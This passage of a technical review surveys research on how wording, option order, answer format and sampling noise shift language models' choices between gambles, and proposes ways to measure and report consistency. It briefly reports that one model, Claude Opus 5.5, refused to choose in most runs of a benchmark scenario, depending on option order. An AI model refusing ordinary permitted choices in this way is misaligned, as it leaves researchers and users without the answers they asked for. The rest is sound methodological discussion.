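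*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) contrasted self-interest with cooperation rather than gains with losses. The study gave 82 models an imaginary vote in which anyone who chooses A survives, while those who choose B die if too few others choose it. One prompt describes the danger to "you", and the other adds that everyone will survive if most people choose B. The models chose B in 4.3% of replies to the first prompt and 68.8% of replies to the second. The share choosing B rose from 0% to 100% for Mistral models, but only from 25% to 35% for DeepSeek models.

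The prompts imply the same outcomes, except that the second omits an exact tie. But the danger of choosing B depends on how others vote, and mentioning universal survival may lead a model to predict more votes for B. Switching could then reflect a different prediction about other people. The researchers also used temperature 0.1, which can turn a modest change in the probability of each answer into a large change in how often the model chooses it.

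### Does reasoning make the difference?

Ge and colleagues found that changing gains to losses hardly affected reasoning models but strongly affected conversational models. The other studies don't show such a clear difference, probably because their problems gave reasoning models less to calculate.

| Study | Possible answers | Can a model calculate which option is better? |
|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | A or B | Yes, the expected values differ |
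| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, no or uncertain | No, the size of the gains and losses is missing |
| Chandramouli and Gernand | A or B | No, the options tie or the odds are vague |
| Imperatrice and colleagues | A choice with probabilities | No, the options tie |
| Payne | Three levels of risk | No, the options tie |
| Wang and Zhang | A or B | Only if the voter cares about nothing but survival |

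Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the steady reasoning models in Ge and colleagues' study, but it changed about a third of its recommendations in Zhang and colleagues' main test. The startup prompt gives the chance of success but not how much the investor could make, so even careful reasoning can't determine whether the investment is worthwhile.

Calculating expected values also does little to reduce the framing effect when the options have equal expected value. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 worked out the expected values correctly in about 85% of its replies to Payne's military stories, but still took more risk in the loss versions. In the border dispute, Claude Sonnet 4's framing effect was +0.64 without its thinking mode and +0.56 with it.

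A model can be consistent because it always breaks ties the same way. When Payne replaced the stories with mathematical notation, o3 and GPT-4o almost always answered that the options were equal. When they had to pick one, they chose the certain option every time, under both gain and loss wording. The stories included other reasons to break the tie, such as deterring an enemy, and those reasons could vary with the wording.

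Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found that gpt-oss-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, was similarly steady when the disease problem appeared as a routine task. The model nearly always took the sure option, and its choices differed by only 2 percentage points between the wordings. When Bose named the experiment in the prompt, the gap grew to 62 points, and in an invented scenario with the same structure it reached 79. The model may have reproduced the result it had learned to associate with such experiments. This may also have affected Chandramouli and Gernand's results, because they told each model that it was taking part in "a decision-making study", though they didn't name the framing effect. Bose tested only one model on framing, with one scenario of each kind.

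The broader evidence on reasoning is also mixed. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models from four families, on 30 scenarios covering framing and five other biases. The reasoning model wasn't less biased in any family, and longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce bias. In Wang and Zhang's vote, the gap between the prompts was 25 points in replies with visible reasoning and 76 points in the rest. But the two sets of replies came from different mixtures of models, and models that showed their reasoning mostly chose A, which guarantees the voter's survival.

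These results fit the idea that reasoning makes choices more consistent when it leads to a definite answer or a fixed rule for breaking ties. A direct test would reword two problems for the same reasoning models, one whose options clearly differ in expected value and one whose options tie, but none of the studies in the table did this. The two equivalent versions of the $5,000 problem in which the chooser can only end up richer would suit the first case.

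## Which prompt changes should leave a choice alone?

A new prompt should not change a model's choice if the options, outcomes and probabilities are the same as before. An extra line break clearly meets this condition, but a remark that the winnings will go to charity may not, because it changes what the outcomes are worth.

| Change | Example | Does the problem stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Bullet points replace plain lines | Yes, if the text stays readable |
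| Paraphrase | "You must choose one option" becomes "Select one option" | Yes, if every fact and number survives |
| Answer format | The model replies in JSON, a structured format for software, instead of with a letter | Yes, but answering may become harder |
| Request for an explanation | The model adds a sentence of explanation | Yes, but the model may reach its answer differently |
| Added remark | "It is a Tuesday", or "Tokens convert to compute credits for you" | It depends on the remark |

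Even a trivial edit can change a model's answer. In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) give an example in which GPT-3.5 classified a question differently after they added a grammatical article to the definition of one category.

For exam questions, experimenters can check an edit against the answer key. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, accept an edit if it leaves the correct answer unchanged and removes no necessary information. A choice between gambles has no answer key, so someone has to compare the two versions directly. Before Zhang and colleagues ran any model, two of them checked that each conversational rewrite kept the decision, the facts, the numbers and the relation between gains and losses.

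*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes a stricter filter. Two judges checked whether each paraphrase kept the meaning and the task's constraints, was natural English and really changed the wording. The researchers dropped any paraphrase that either judge failed on any of these tests. On the 262 prompts that remained, the paper reports no reliable change in the choices of four models, though careless rewording could still have an effect.

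*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats typos, line breaks and synonyms as minor edits that a model should withstand, but treats a full rewrite of the sentences as a new measuring instrument. This seems too lenient for decision problems, since description invariance requires the same choice under any wording of the same options. It still makes sense to report the two kinds of edit separately, because a model that changes its choice after a line break has a more basic problem than one that changes it only after a full rewrite.

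### Asking for an explanation

A request for an explanation is the hardest case. The two options are unchanged, so invariance requires the same preference. The user also presumably wants the reason for the choice the model would have made without the request.

A model computes each token from the text before it, so if it writes out its working before its answer, the answer depends on the working. Someone who takes the $3,500 at a glance, but takes the gamble after multiplying 0.80 by $5,000, may have corrected a hasty judgement rather than revealed unstable preferences. A switch after a request for an explanation is therefore a real inconsistency, but it may be in how well the model calculates rather than in what it prefers. Prompt consistency doesn't distinguish between the two, because it doesn't take into account which option is better.

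It also matters whether the explanation comes before or after the letter. Ge and colleagues asked for "'A' or 'B' plus one brief sentence for explanation", which suggests putting the letter first but doesn't require it. When a conversational model writes the letter first, the explanation comes too late to influence the choice, so only the request for one can have an effect. The researchers acknowledge that they did not separate the two cases. Running one prompt that asks for the explanation first and another that asks for the letter first would separate them.

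Their results compare each model with economicus, the risk-neutral chooser:

| Models | With one sentence | With brief mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Most conversational models | Closer to economicus than with no explanation | Often less close than with one sentence |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Less close than with no explanation | Less close than with no explanation |
| GPT-5.1, DeepSeek R1, Olmo 3 7B Think, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Little change | Little change |
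| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Like most conversational models | Like most conversational models |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking, Olmo 3 32B Think | No difference | Significant change |

Surprisingly, one sentence often helped more than mathematics. Ge and colleagues suggest that conversational models lack training in mathematical reasoning, so asking for it makes them write more without choosing better. Another possible cause is the limit of 1,024 tokens per reply. A long calculation could reach the limit before the model named an option, and the researchers excluded such replies from the choice probabilities.

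Short requests in a prompt can strongly affect small models' answers. *Composition Collapse* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 122 questions that required combining facts. Removing a request for one to four sentences of reasoning changed the model's final answer to most of them.

Answer formats can interfere with reasoning too. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) compared instructions to answer hard mathematics problems in detailed prose with instructions to answer in JSON. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 80.7% of the problems in prose and 52.5% in JSON, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved about 89% either way. The two sets of instructions were equally detailed, so prompt length probably doesn't explain Haiku's drop. Haiku apparently had difficulty reasoning while also filling in the required structure. If a model chooses a different gamble when it has to answer in JSON, the cause may be the same.

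### Why more prompts give a lower score

Prompt consistency falls as the gap between the highest and lowest choice probabilities across prompts widens. Adding a prompt can raise the highest value or lower the lowest, but it can't narrow the gap, so the score can only stay the same or fall.

Suppose the choice probabilities for a problem follow a bell curve around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between prompts. The average results would be:

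| Number of prompts | Highest minus lowest | Consistency score | Average pairwise difference | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The same model scores 0.83 with three prompts and 0.59 with thirty, so Ge and colleagues' scores aren't comparable with highest-minus-lowest scores from a larger set of prompts. The average pairwise difference, which is the difference in choice probability between two prompts averaged over every possible pair, doesn't depend on the number of prompts. The standard deviation rises only slightly as prompts are added.

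With exactly three prompts, the average pairwise difference is always two-thirds of the gap between the highest and lowest values, so it adds no information. With more prompts, it distinguishes a single odd result from widespread instability. Errica and colleagues offer another measure, which they call sensitivity. They pool a model's answers across all rewordings of a question and calculate

S = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_C ln p_C) / ln C

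where C is the number of possible answers and each p is the share of one answer in the pool. S is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if its answers are evenly spread. Three invented models, each tested on thirty prompts, show how the measures differ:

| Choice probability of the gamble | Highest minus lowest | Average pairwise difference | Standard deviation | Sensitivity S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
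| 0.9 in 29 prompts, 0.5 in one | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 in 15 prompts, 0.5 in 15 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 in all 30 prompts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The last model is unaffected by wording but gets the worst possible sensitivity score, because pooling the answers mixes randomness in the model's answers with the effect of the prompt. Errica and colleagues largely avoid this by running their models at temperature zero on thirty rewordings of each task description. Their measure would be misleading at temperature 1, which Ge and colleagues used.

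Errica and colleagues also define a "consistency" score, but it compares a model's answers to different questions from the same category. Suppose a model classifies two questions that are both about a person. Across the rewordings, it answers "person" 90% of the time for one question and 60% for the other, and otherwise answers "place". The two sets of answers differ by 30 percentage points, so the score is 0.7. A high score means that rewording affects similar questions in similar ways. Gambles don't belong to categories with a correct label, so this score has no direct equivalent for them.

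### One gamble in dozens of versions

The largest set of prompt changes for a single gamble comes from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between a gamble, with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a 50% chance of nothing, and a sure number of tokens. The tokens were imaginary prizes, not pieces of text. The sure amount ranged from 5 to 15, giving eleven choices, and each model faced every choice 50 times.

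The researchers then fitted a curve to the share of sure choices at each amount. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's certainty equivalent. They repeated this after changing the prompt in several ways:

- **Rewrites.** They changed how the prompt gave the odds ("5 in 10 times" instead of "50% chance"), how it displayed the options, which introductory sentences it included and its tone, which ranged from legal to fairy-tale. The paper counts 37 versions, although its appendix lists only 31, including the original.
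- **Remarks.** They added a sentence or short passage about, for example, who would see the answer, what the tokens were worth or how igneous rocks form. The 31 versions include one with no remark.
- **Order.** Either the sure amount or the gamble came first.
- **Presentation.** The model saw all eleven choices together or each one separately.
- **Answer format.** The model answered by multiple choice, in JSON or in its own words.

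The table shows how far each model's certainty equivalent varied, in tokens. Larger numbers mean less stable choices.

| Model | Order | Presentation | Answer format | Rewrites | Remarks | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0.185 | 0 | 0 | 0.030 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 | 0 | 0 | 0.034 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.950 | 1.459 | 0.431 | 0.860 | 0.907 | 0.312 |

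Claude Opus 5 was the least stable model in every column. Mikaelson and colleagues call it "substantially more stable" than the others, which contradicts both their own figures and their later description of the other three as near-perfectly stable.

The figure for repeated runs is a standard deviation, while the others are differences between the highest and lowest certainty equivalents. For rewrites and remarks, the researchers calculated the difference after leaving out a fifth of the versions, so the full gaps may be larger. The number of versions also affects the comparison between columns. For Opus 5, the two order versions differ by 0.950 tokens. If the retained rewrites span 0.860 tokens, the average difference between two of them is at most about 0.45. Order therefore had at least twice the effect of a typical rewrite.

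In terms of choices, Opus 5's instability is moderate. If order shifts the curve by 0.950 tokens without changing its shape, the choice probabilities change by about 0.950 in total over the eleven sure amounts, or 0.09 on average. This gives an order consistency of about 0.91. Most of the change is near the amount where the model switches, so a test that offered only that amount could give a much lower score.

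Prompts could have small effects and still produce the zeros in the other rows. The sure amounts are whole numbers, so a model that always gambles against 9 tokens and always takes a sure 10 gets a certainty equivalent of about 9.5. Its true switching point could move from 9.1 to 9.9 without changing any answers. For this reason, Mikaelson and colleagues also treat a result of 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality, although the gamble is worth 10 tokens on average. At 10 tokens the options tie, and such a model takes the sure one.

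Some of the prompt changes also alter the decision problem. Two of the rewrites tell the model that its goal is to maximise its tokens, which gives a cautious chooser good reason to gamble more. In some of the researchers' more realistic scenarios, adding a goal like this caused most of the instability. One remark links the tokens to computing credits for the model and another links them to a charity donation, so a change of choice could be sensible. Mikaelson and colleagues also included six irrelevant remarks as a control, such as the statement that it is a Tuesday, which give no reason to choose differently. A separate score for those would be a fairer test than the combined figure.

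Showing all eleven choices together may also change more than the layout, because the list gives the model a range to compare each offer with, and people can use such ranges as a guide. Presentation had the largest effect on Opus 5, so that model's highest figure comes from a change where it is more debatable whether the choice should stay the same.

A certainty equivalent also leaves out refusals. Mikaelson and colleagues excluded the newer Claude Opus 5.5 from their main analysis because it refused to choose so often. In a scenario about how much autonomy an AI system should have, the model refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first.

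The researchers also tested fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, in up to three sizes. They changed only the order, presentation and answer format, and whether the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer. The models' choices generally varied less across prompts with each generation, and larger models varied less than smaller ones of the same generation. The small GPT-5.4 models varied more than this trend would predict. As the full-size models became more consistent, they also became more risk-neutral. GPT-4.1 had a certainty equivalent of 7.57, GPT-5.1 had one of 9.29, and GPT-5.6 reached 9.49.

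### Is the scoring to blame?

Some apparent effects of prompts come from how researchers score the answers. If a program searches for "2" and the model replies "the second option", the program marks a correct answer as wrong. Another common method ignores the reply and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers. A new prompt can then change the score without changing the reply a user would see.

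Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that such methods account for much of the reported prompt sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model judged whether each reply matched the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

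The models' rankings also became more similar across templates. Among four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. For the same four models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it rose less, from 0.15 to 0.50. Hua and colleagues also report a higher figure of 0.90, but it includes three proprietary models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of better scoring. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions was as stable as the model judge, which supports the view that crude scoring is at fault.

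However, their own check with human scorers shows that some sensitivity is real. The scorers assessed answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. For 27% of the questions, and 48% of those from GPQA Diamond, the answers were right under some templates and wrong under others. Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge was almost constant even though its answers to 14% of the sampled questions changed between right and wrong, presumably because gains and losses cancelled out.

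Scoring errors still matter for leading models. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest on linguistic puzzles, better answer extraction raised a Claude Opus model's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0. These gains show how large scoring errors can be, but not how much they vary between prompts.

Romanou and colleagues provide the main evidence on the other side. They made small changes to six multiple-choice tests and measured how many percentage points each model's accuracy fell under the worst change of each kind:

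| Model | Typos and spacing | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and answer formats, whereas Romanou and colleagues found the largest effects mainly from typos and extra characters. Paraphrases did little harm to most models, though GPT-5 was the clear exception. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by tidying the language. Romanou and colleagues also estimate that prompt changes account for up to half of the variation in whether a model's answers are correct. They ran each prompt only once, so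 they treat this as an upper limit.

Other studies found that results differed between whole versions of a task. *DoubtBench* (2026) presented 330 tasks in three forms, one of them a realistic scenario. The result, correct or incorrect, was the same across all three forms 81.3% of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two models a pair of supposedly equivalent instructions for judging answers. GPT-4o mini preferred the same answer under both instructions on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1 mini did so on 7 of 10. But only one of the instructions asked for step-by-step work, so this small test did not measure the effect of paraphrasing alone.

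These results complicate using a model as the scorer. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a judge model may hide the tested model's prompt sensitivity while adding some of its own. Researchers can check for this by rewording the judge's instructions as well.

Scoring errors are a less likely explanation for inconsistent choices between two gambles. In Ge and colleagues' study, a formatting failure would remove an answer, not turn a choice of the gamble into a choice of the sure sum. Such failures could distort the choice probability only if they were more common when the model favoured one option.

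Evidence about how prompts affect accuracy may also be a poor guide to how they affect preferences. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) separates questions with correct answers from questions about beliefs, and cites several studies in which paraphrases, labels and forced choices changed models' survey answers. The safest approach is to test the choices themselves under many prompts. Adding more gambles is no substitute, because the uncertainty from relying on one prompt does not shrink as the number of questions grows (*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, 2026).

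## How much of the inconsistency is sampling noise?

Even a model with no order effect will usually get an order consistency score below 1, because its choices vary from run to run. Suppose a model picks the gamble with probability 0.5 in both orders. In ten runs of each, it might pick the gamble six times in one order and four times in the other, a gap of 0.2. The score uses the absolute size of each gap, so averaging over many problems doesn't cancel out these chance gaps.

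If a model has the same choice probability p in both orders and answers n times in each, the expected gap is approximately

2 × √(p(1 − p) / (πn))

At p = 0.5 and n = 10, the exact figure is 0.176, so the model scores about 0.82 on average. Four times as many runs would halve the gap. With three prompts instead of two orders, the expected gap between the highest and lowest shares is 1.5 times as large. The table shows the average scores of models that restatements don't affect at all:

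| True choice probability in every version | Two orders, 10 runs | Two orders, 50 runs | Three prompts, 10 runs | Three prompts, 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All of these models should score 1, but only the one that always gives the same answer does. Small samples therefore favour decisive models in any comparison. They also make models look more decisive than they are. In ten tosses of a fair coin, for example, the more common side comes up 62% of the time on average, not 50%.

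This bias probably explains some of the difference between reasoning and conversational models in the study by Ge and colleagues, because the reasoning models were more decisive and each prompt ran only ten times. It is unlikely to explain most of the difference, because running each prompt fifty times would have removed more than half of any gap caused by noise, and the researchers found that fifty runs changed little.

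### Same-prompt baselines

The simplest way to correct for sampling noise is to measure it, by running one order in two separate batches of ten and calculating the consistency score between the batches as if they were different orders. Any shortfall from 1 is noise, except for any part caused by changes in the model or its servers between batches. Measuring the noise in prompt consistency requires three batches of the same prompt.

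Zhang and colleagues measured a baseline of this kind in the conversational part of their study of advice by having three models answer each prompt three times. Answers to the same prompt disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 5.6% to 8.7%). Answers to the gain and loss versions disagreed in 34.3% (31.5% to 37.1%), more than noise alone can plausibly explain.

For a choice between two options, the difference between these rates has an exact meaning. If the choice probabilities in the two versions are p₁ and p₂, then

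disagreement across versions − average disagreement within versions = (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose a model chooses the gamble 60% of the time in one version of a problem and 40% of the time in the other. Its answers will differ in 52% of comparisons across versions and 48% of comparisons within a version. The excess is only 4 percentage points, although the choice probability moved by 20. A small excess is therefore compatible with a substantial effect when a model's choices are close to evenly split.

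Zhang and colleagues' models could give three answers, so the 27-point excess isn't a simple square. But the excess can't be more than 100 points for any matched pair of prompts, so the wording must have affected at least about 27% of the pairs. When the prompts gave both probabilities, the gain and loss versions contained the same sentence, and the answers to them differed 6.7% of the time, which is effectively a second measurement of the noise.

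Other measures of prompt sensitivity also need a baseline. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) uses a ratio of variances and notes that a model with no sensitivity to the prompt still scores 1/n with n samples, so a score of 0.1 with ten samples indicates no sensitivity.

### Subtracting the expected gap

An experimenter can calculate the gap that chance would produce and subtract it, without running extra batches. The invented order example from earlier had counts of 7 and 7, 9 and 5, and 4 and 2 out of ten, for a score of 0.80. If the order made no difference and the totals for each problem stayed the same, chance would produce an average gap of 0.156. Subtracting this from the observed gap of 0.20 leaves 0.044 and raises the score to about 0.96.

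This correction subtracts too much when the order really matters. If a model's true choice probabilities are 0.9 in one order and 0.5 in the other, ten runs of each will show an average gap of about 0.40, which is already right, and subtracting 0.156 would leave only about 0.24. The squared-difference formula above is correct on average whether the true gap is large or small. Its individual estimates can be negative, so the experimenter should average them over problems before taking a square root.

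### Could chance produce the whole gap?

A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one:

1. For each problem, pool the answers from both orders.
2. Deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Recalculate the average gap over all problems.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one.

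In the invented example, this happens about 43% of the time, so a score of 0.80 is no evidence of an order effect. Even the change from 9 of 10 runs to 5 of 10 on the $5,000 problem has a p-value of 0.14 on its own. With the same shares from fifty runs instead of ten, chance would be a very poor explanation.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) applied such a test to two Llama 3.1 models that answered yes-or-no questions about 100 medical cases. They ran each prompt ten times at temperature 0.7 and tested four kinds of edit, including swapping the patient's gender. Many cases contributed nothing to the test because all 20 answers, ten to the original prompt and ten to the edited one, were the same, so reshuffling them made no difference. Depending on the edit, question and model, 7 to 80 of the 100 cases were informative.

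On one question, the gender swap moved the two models' answers by almost exactly the same amount. The change was statistically significant only for the larger model, whose answers varied less between runs. Researchers comparing models therefore shouldn't use a significance test in place of the size of the effect.

Showing that an effect exceeds sampling noise also doesn't show that the intended change caused it. Yang and colleagues found larger shifts than repeated sampling would produce in 14 of 24 tests, but only 2 of those 14 also exceeded the effect of a paraphrase. The paraphrase test was stricter in other ways too, so the change of baseline may not explain the whole drop from 14 to 2. For choices between gambles, a paraphrase baseline would help to distinguish a specific order bias from a general sensitivity to edits, though either would violate description invariance.

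The same method works for free-text replies. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare how similar replies are within and across prompts, then shuffle the replies. Shuffling reuses the existing replies, so it needs no further calls to the model.

### A model with an effect for each problem

A permutation test gives a p-value for the whole set of problems, but not an estimate of how the order effect varies among them. A logistic regression can provide one:

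log-odds of the reference option = baselineᵢ + (b + bᵢ) × position

Position is +½ when the reference option comes first and −½ when it comes second. Each problem has its own baseline, so the preferred option can differ between problems. The average advantage of coming first is b, and bᵢ is how much that advantage differs from the average on problem i. The regression treats differences between runs of the same prompt as chance. If b is close to zero but the bᵢ vary widely, coming first helps an option on some problems and hurts it on others.

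Chandramouli and Gernand fitted a simpler regression, with a separate baseline for each topic but not a separate wording effect. Some of their models chose the safe option in every gain-worded run, which would make ordinary logistic regression produce infinite estimates, so they used Firth regression, which keeps the estimates finite.

Estimating the spread of the bᵢ requires many problems. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates how imprecise such estimates can be with few cases, using simulated ratings of 120 short texts with four prompts and three models. The estimated variance between prompts was 0.053, but with only four prompts its 95% interval ran from 0.016 to 0.996. Three pairs of prospects, as in Ge and colleagues' study, would leave a similar uncertainty about other gambles.

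### Why more runs can't replace more problems

Zhang and colleagues wanted to generalise to new scenarios, so they calculated their confidence interval using a bootstrap that resampled whole scenarios. Each of the 5,000 rounds drew 240 scenarios from the original 240, allowing repeats, and included every answer to each scenario drawn. This gave an interval of 30.5% to 34.4% around their main figure of 32.4%. Treating all 6,644 comparisons as independent would give roughly 31.3% to 33.5%, which is too narrow because answers about the same scenario tend to be similar.

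Ge and colleagues resampled runs but kept the three pairs of prospects fixed. Their analysis suggests that the same two groups of models would appear if someone repeated the prompts, but it provides little evidence about other gambles. It also can't correct the small-sample bias, because it treats the observed shares, including any chance gaps between them, as the true probabilities. Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge that their intervals have the same limited scope.

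Suppose an experimenter can afford 600 replies and wants to estimate the average advantage of being listed first. Assume that choices are close to 50–50 and that the true advantage varies between problems with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points:

| Problems | Runs per order | Standard error of the average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 15 points |
| 30 | 10 | 6 points |
| 300 | 1 | 4 points |

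With three problems, the standard error would be about 14 points even with unlimited runs. The last design gives the most precise average, but with one run per order, we can't tell how much of the variation is noise.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much repeated runs can narrow the confidence interval for a model's score on 99 programming problems. Unlimited repetition would narrow it by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. On average, models got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems, so repetition had little noise to remove. Pooling all the runs as if they were independent made the interval about half as wide as it should have been for predicting scores on new problems.

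Repeated runs may help more with consistency scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that noise between runs usually exceeded noise from the choice of questions. A question's difficulty affects both models, so much of it cancels in the comparison. Order consistency also compares answers to the same problem, so difficulty should cancel in a similar way. However, the order effect can still vary widely between problems. It did in Buchanan and Foster's tests, where repeating the easy choices would not have revealed the effect on close ones, however many runs were used.

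Kishore's simulation also shows why agreement between runs can mislead. Repeated runs of a single prompt and model had a reliability of about 0.93. When Kishore counted differences between prompts and models as error too, the reliability of a single rating was 0.74. Five runs raised it to 0.78, while one run of each of four prompts raised it to 0.84. Kishore set the variances in this artificial data, so the figures illustrate the method and don't describe real models.

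### What temperature 0 removes

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random sampling of tokens, usually the largest source of noise, but not the differences caused by rounding. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that when the same prompts were run repeatedly at temperature 0, about 24% of GPT-4o mini's outputs and 9% of Llama 3.1 8B's were distinct. Outputs with different wording can contain the same choice, but Zhang and colleagues' 7.1%, also measured at temperature 0, is disagreement in the recommendation itself.

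Noise affects close choices most. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts alongside different batches of other prompts and recorded the token probabilities of four open models. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not reduce the effects of order or wording, and it changes the choice probabilities. Wang points out that averaging over runs reduces noise without changing the expected result, whereas lowering the temperature changes both. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* notes that more runs at one temperature can't show what would happen at another.

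*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that users can't set GPT-5's temperature. Zhang and colleagues list GPT-5 at temperature 0 along with their other models, so it's unclear what temperature the model actually ran at.

### How to show that a model is stable

A test that finds no significant effect may have been too small to detect one, so it is evidence of stability only if it rules out effects large enough to matter. For example, if a model takes the gamble in all ten runs of a prompt, its true probability of choosing it could still be as low as 0.74, which would produce ten gambles in a row about 5% of the time.

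Chandramouli and Gernand set a threshold of 10 percentage points for a model's framing gap. They counted the gap as within the threshold only if the whole 95% confidence interval lay between −10 and +10. They called the model "swayed" if the gap was at least 10 points and the interval excluded zero, and they called all other results inconclusive.

| Model and number of cards | Gap in points | 95% interval | Label |
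|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, 2 cards | 1.7 | −3.0 to 6.7 | Within threshold |
| GPT-4.1, 4 cards | 4.2 | 0.3 to 9.4 | Within threshold |
| GPT-4o, 4 cards | 5.8 | 1.5 to 11.6 | Inconclusive |
| Qwen3 235B, 4 cards | 10.0 | 4.8 to 16.7 | Swayed |

GPT-4.1's interval excludes zero, so its gap is probably real, but the gap is small enough to be within the threshold. GPT-4o's gap is slightly larger, and more runs might have shown whether it is within the threshold too. Of the 18 combinations of model and card limit, 2 were within the threshold, 6 were inconclusive and 10 were swayed.

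The choice of threshold matters because, of the 24 results that include the runs without cards, none would fall within 5 points and six would fall within 15. The researchers chose 10 points after their first 360 runs but before the other 11,160, which limited their freedom to pick a threshold that suited the results.

This standard requires many runs. If a model's choice probability is near 0.5, bringing the interval within 10 points takes almost 200 runs of each version, even when the observed gap is zero. At a choice probability of 0.95, roughly 40 of each are enough. Ten runs can't establish stability on a single close choice, though a study can establish a small average effect by combining many problems.

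### A protocol for reporting consistency

1. Test as many different problems as the budget allows, including close choices, and run every version equally often. Ten runs per version is a reasonable minimum for estimating choice probabilities. Use the temperature that users will encounter, and record the exact model version and dates.
2. Run extra batches of the same prompt and publish their score beside the consistency score. The batches should match the real test in size and number.
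3. Report decisiveness and the choice probabilities for each problem, so that readers can see whether a model was stable or merely indecisive.
4. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole problems, with all their versions and runs. Before seeing the results, decide how large a change would matter, and call a model stable only if the interval rules out changes of that size.
5. Report invalid answers separately for every version. If ten runs give six gambles, two sure choices and two invalid replies, the gamble's share is 75% of the valid answers, but it could be anywhere from 60% to 80% if the invalid replies had contained choices. Recalculate the score at both extremes to see whether the missing answers could change the conclusion.

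## Why are some answers steadier, and what makes them so?

A model's choice depends on how strongly it prefers one option and how far the order or wording pushes it towards the other. Suppose being listed first adds 2 points to an option's internal score. If the gamble would otherwise score 1 point higher than the alternative, the model will choose it 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% of the time when it comes second. If the gamble would otherwise score 5 points higher, those rates are 99.9% and 95%. Answers can therefore become steadier because the push gets weaker or because the preference gets stronger.

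### Where position and letter preferences come from

Language models process each token in a prompt using only the tokens before it, a restriction called causal masking. In the $5,000 problem, the model can use the first option when processing the second, but not the reverse. Swapping the options therefore changes the computation, even though the problem stays the same.

According to MIT's *Unpacking the bias of large language models*, causal masking can make a model give too much weight to the beginning of a text, and extra layers amplify this because they use the early parts more often. *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) reports that models also pay disproportionate attention to the first few tokens, whatever they mean. It adds that most models encode the distance between tokens in a way that weakens distant links, which favours recent text. These opposing influences may help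 explain why some models prefer the first option and others the last.

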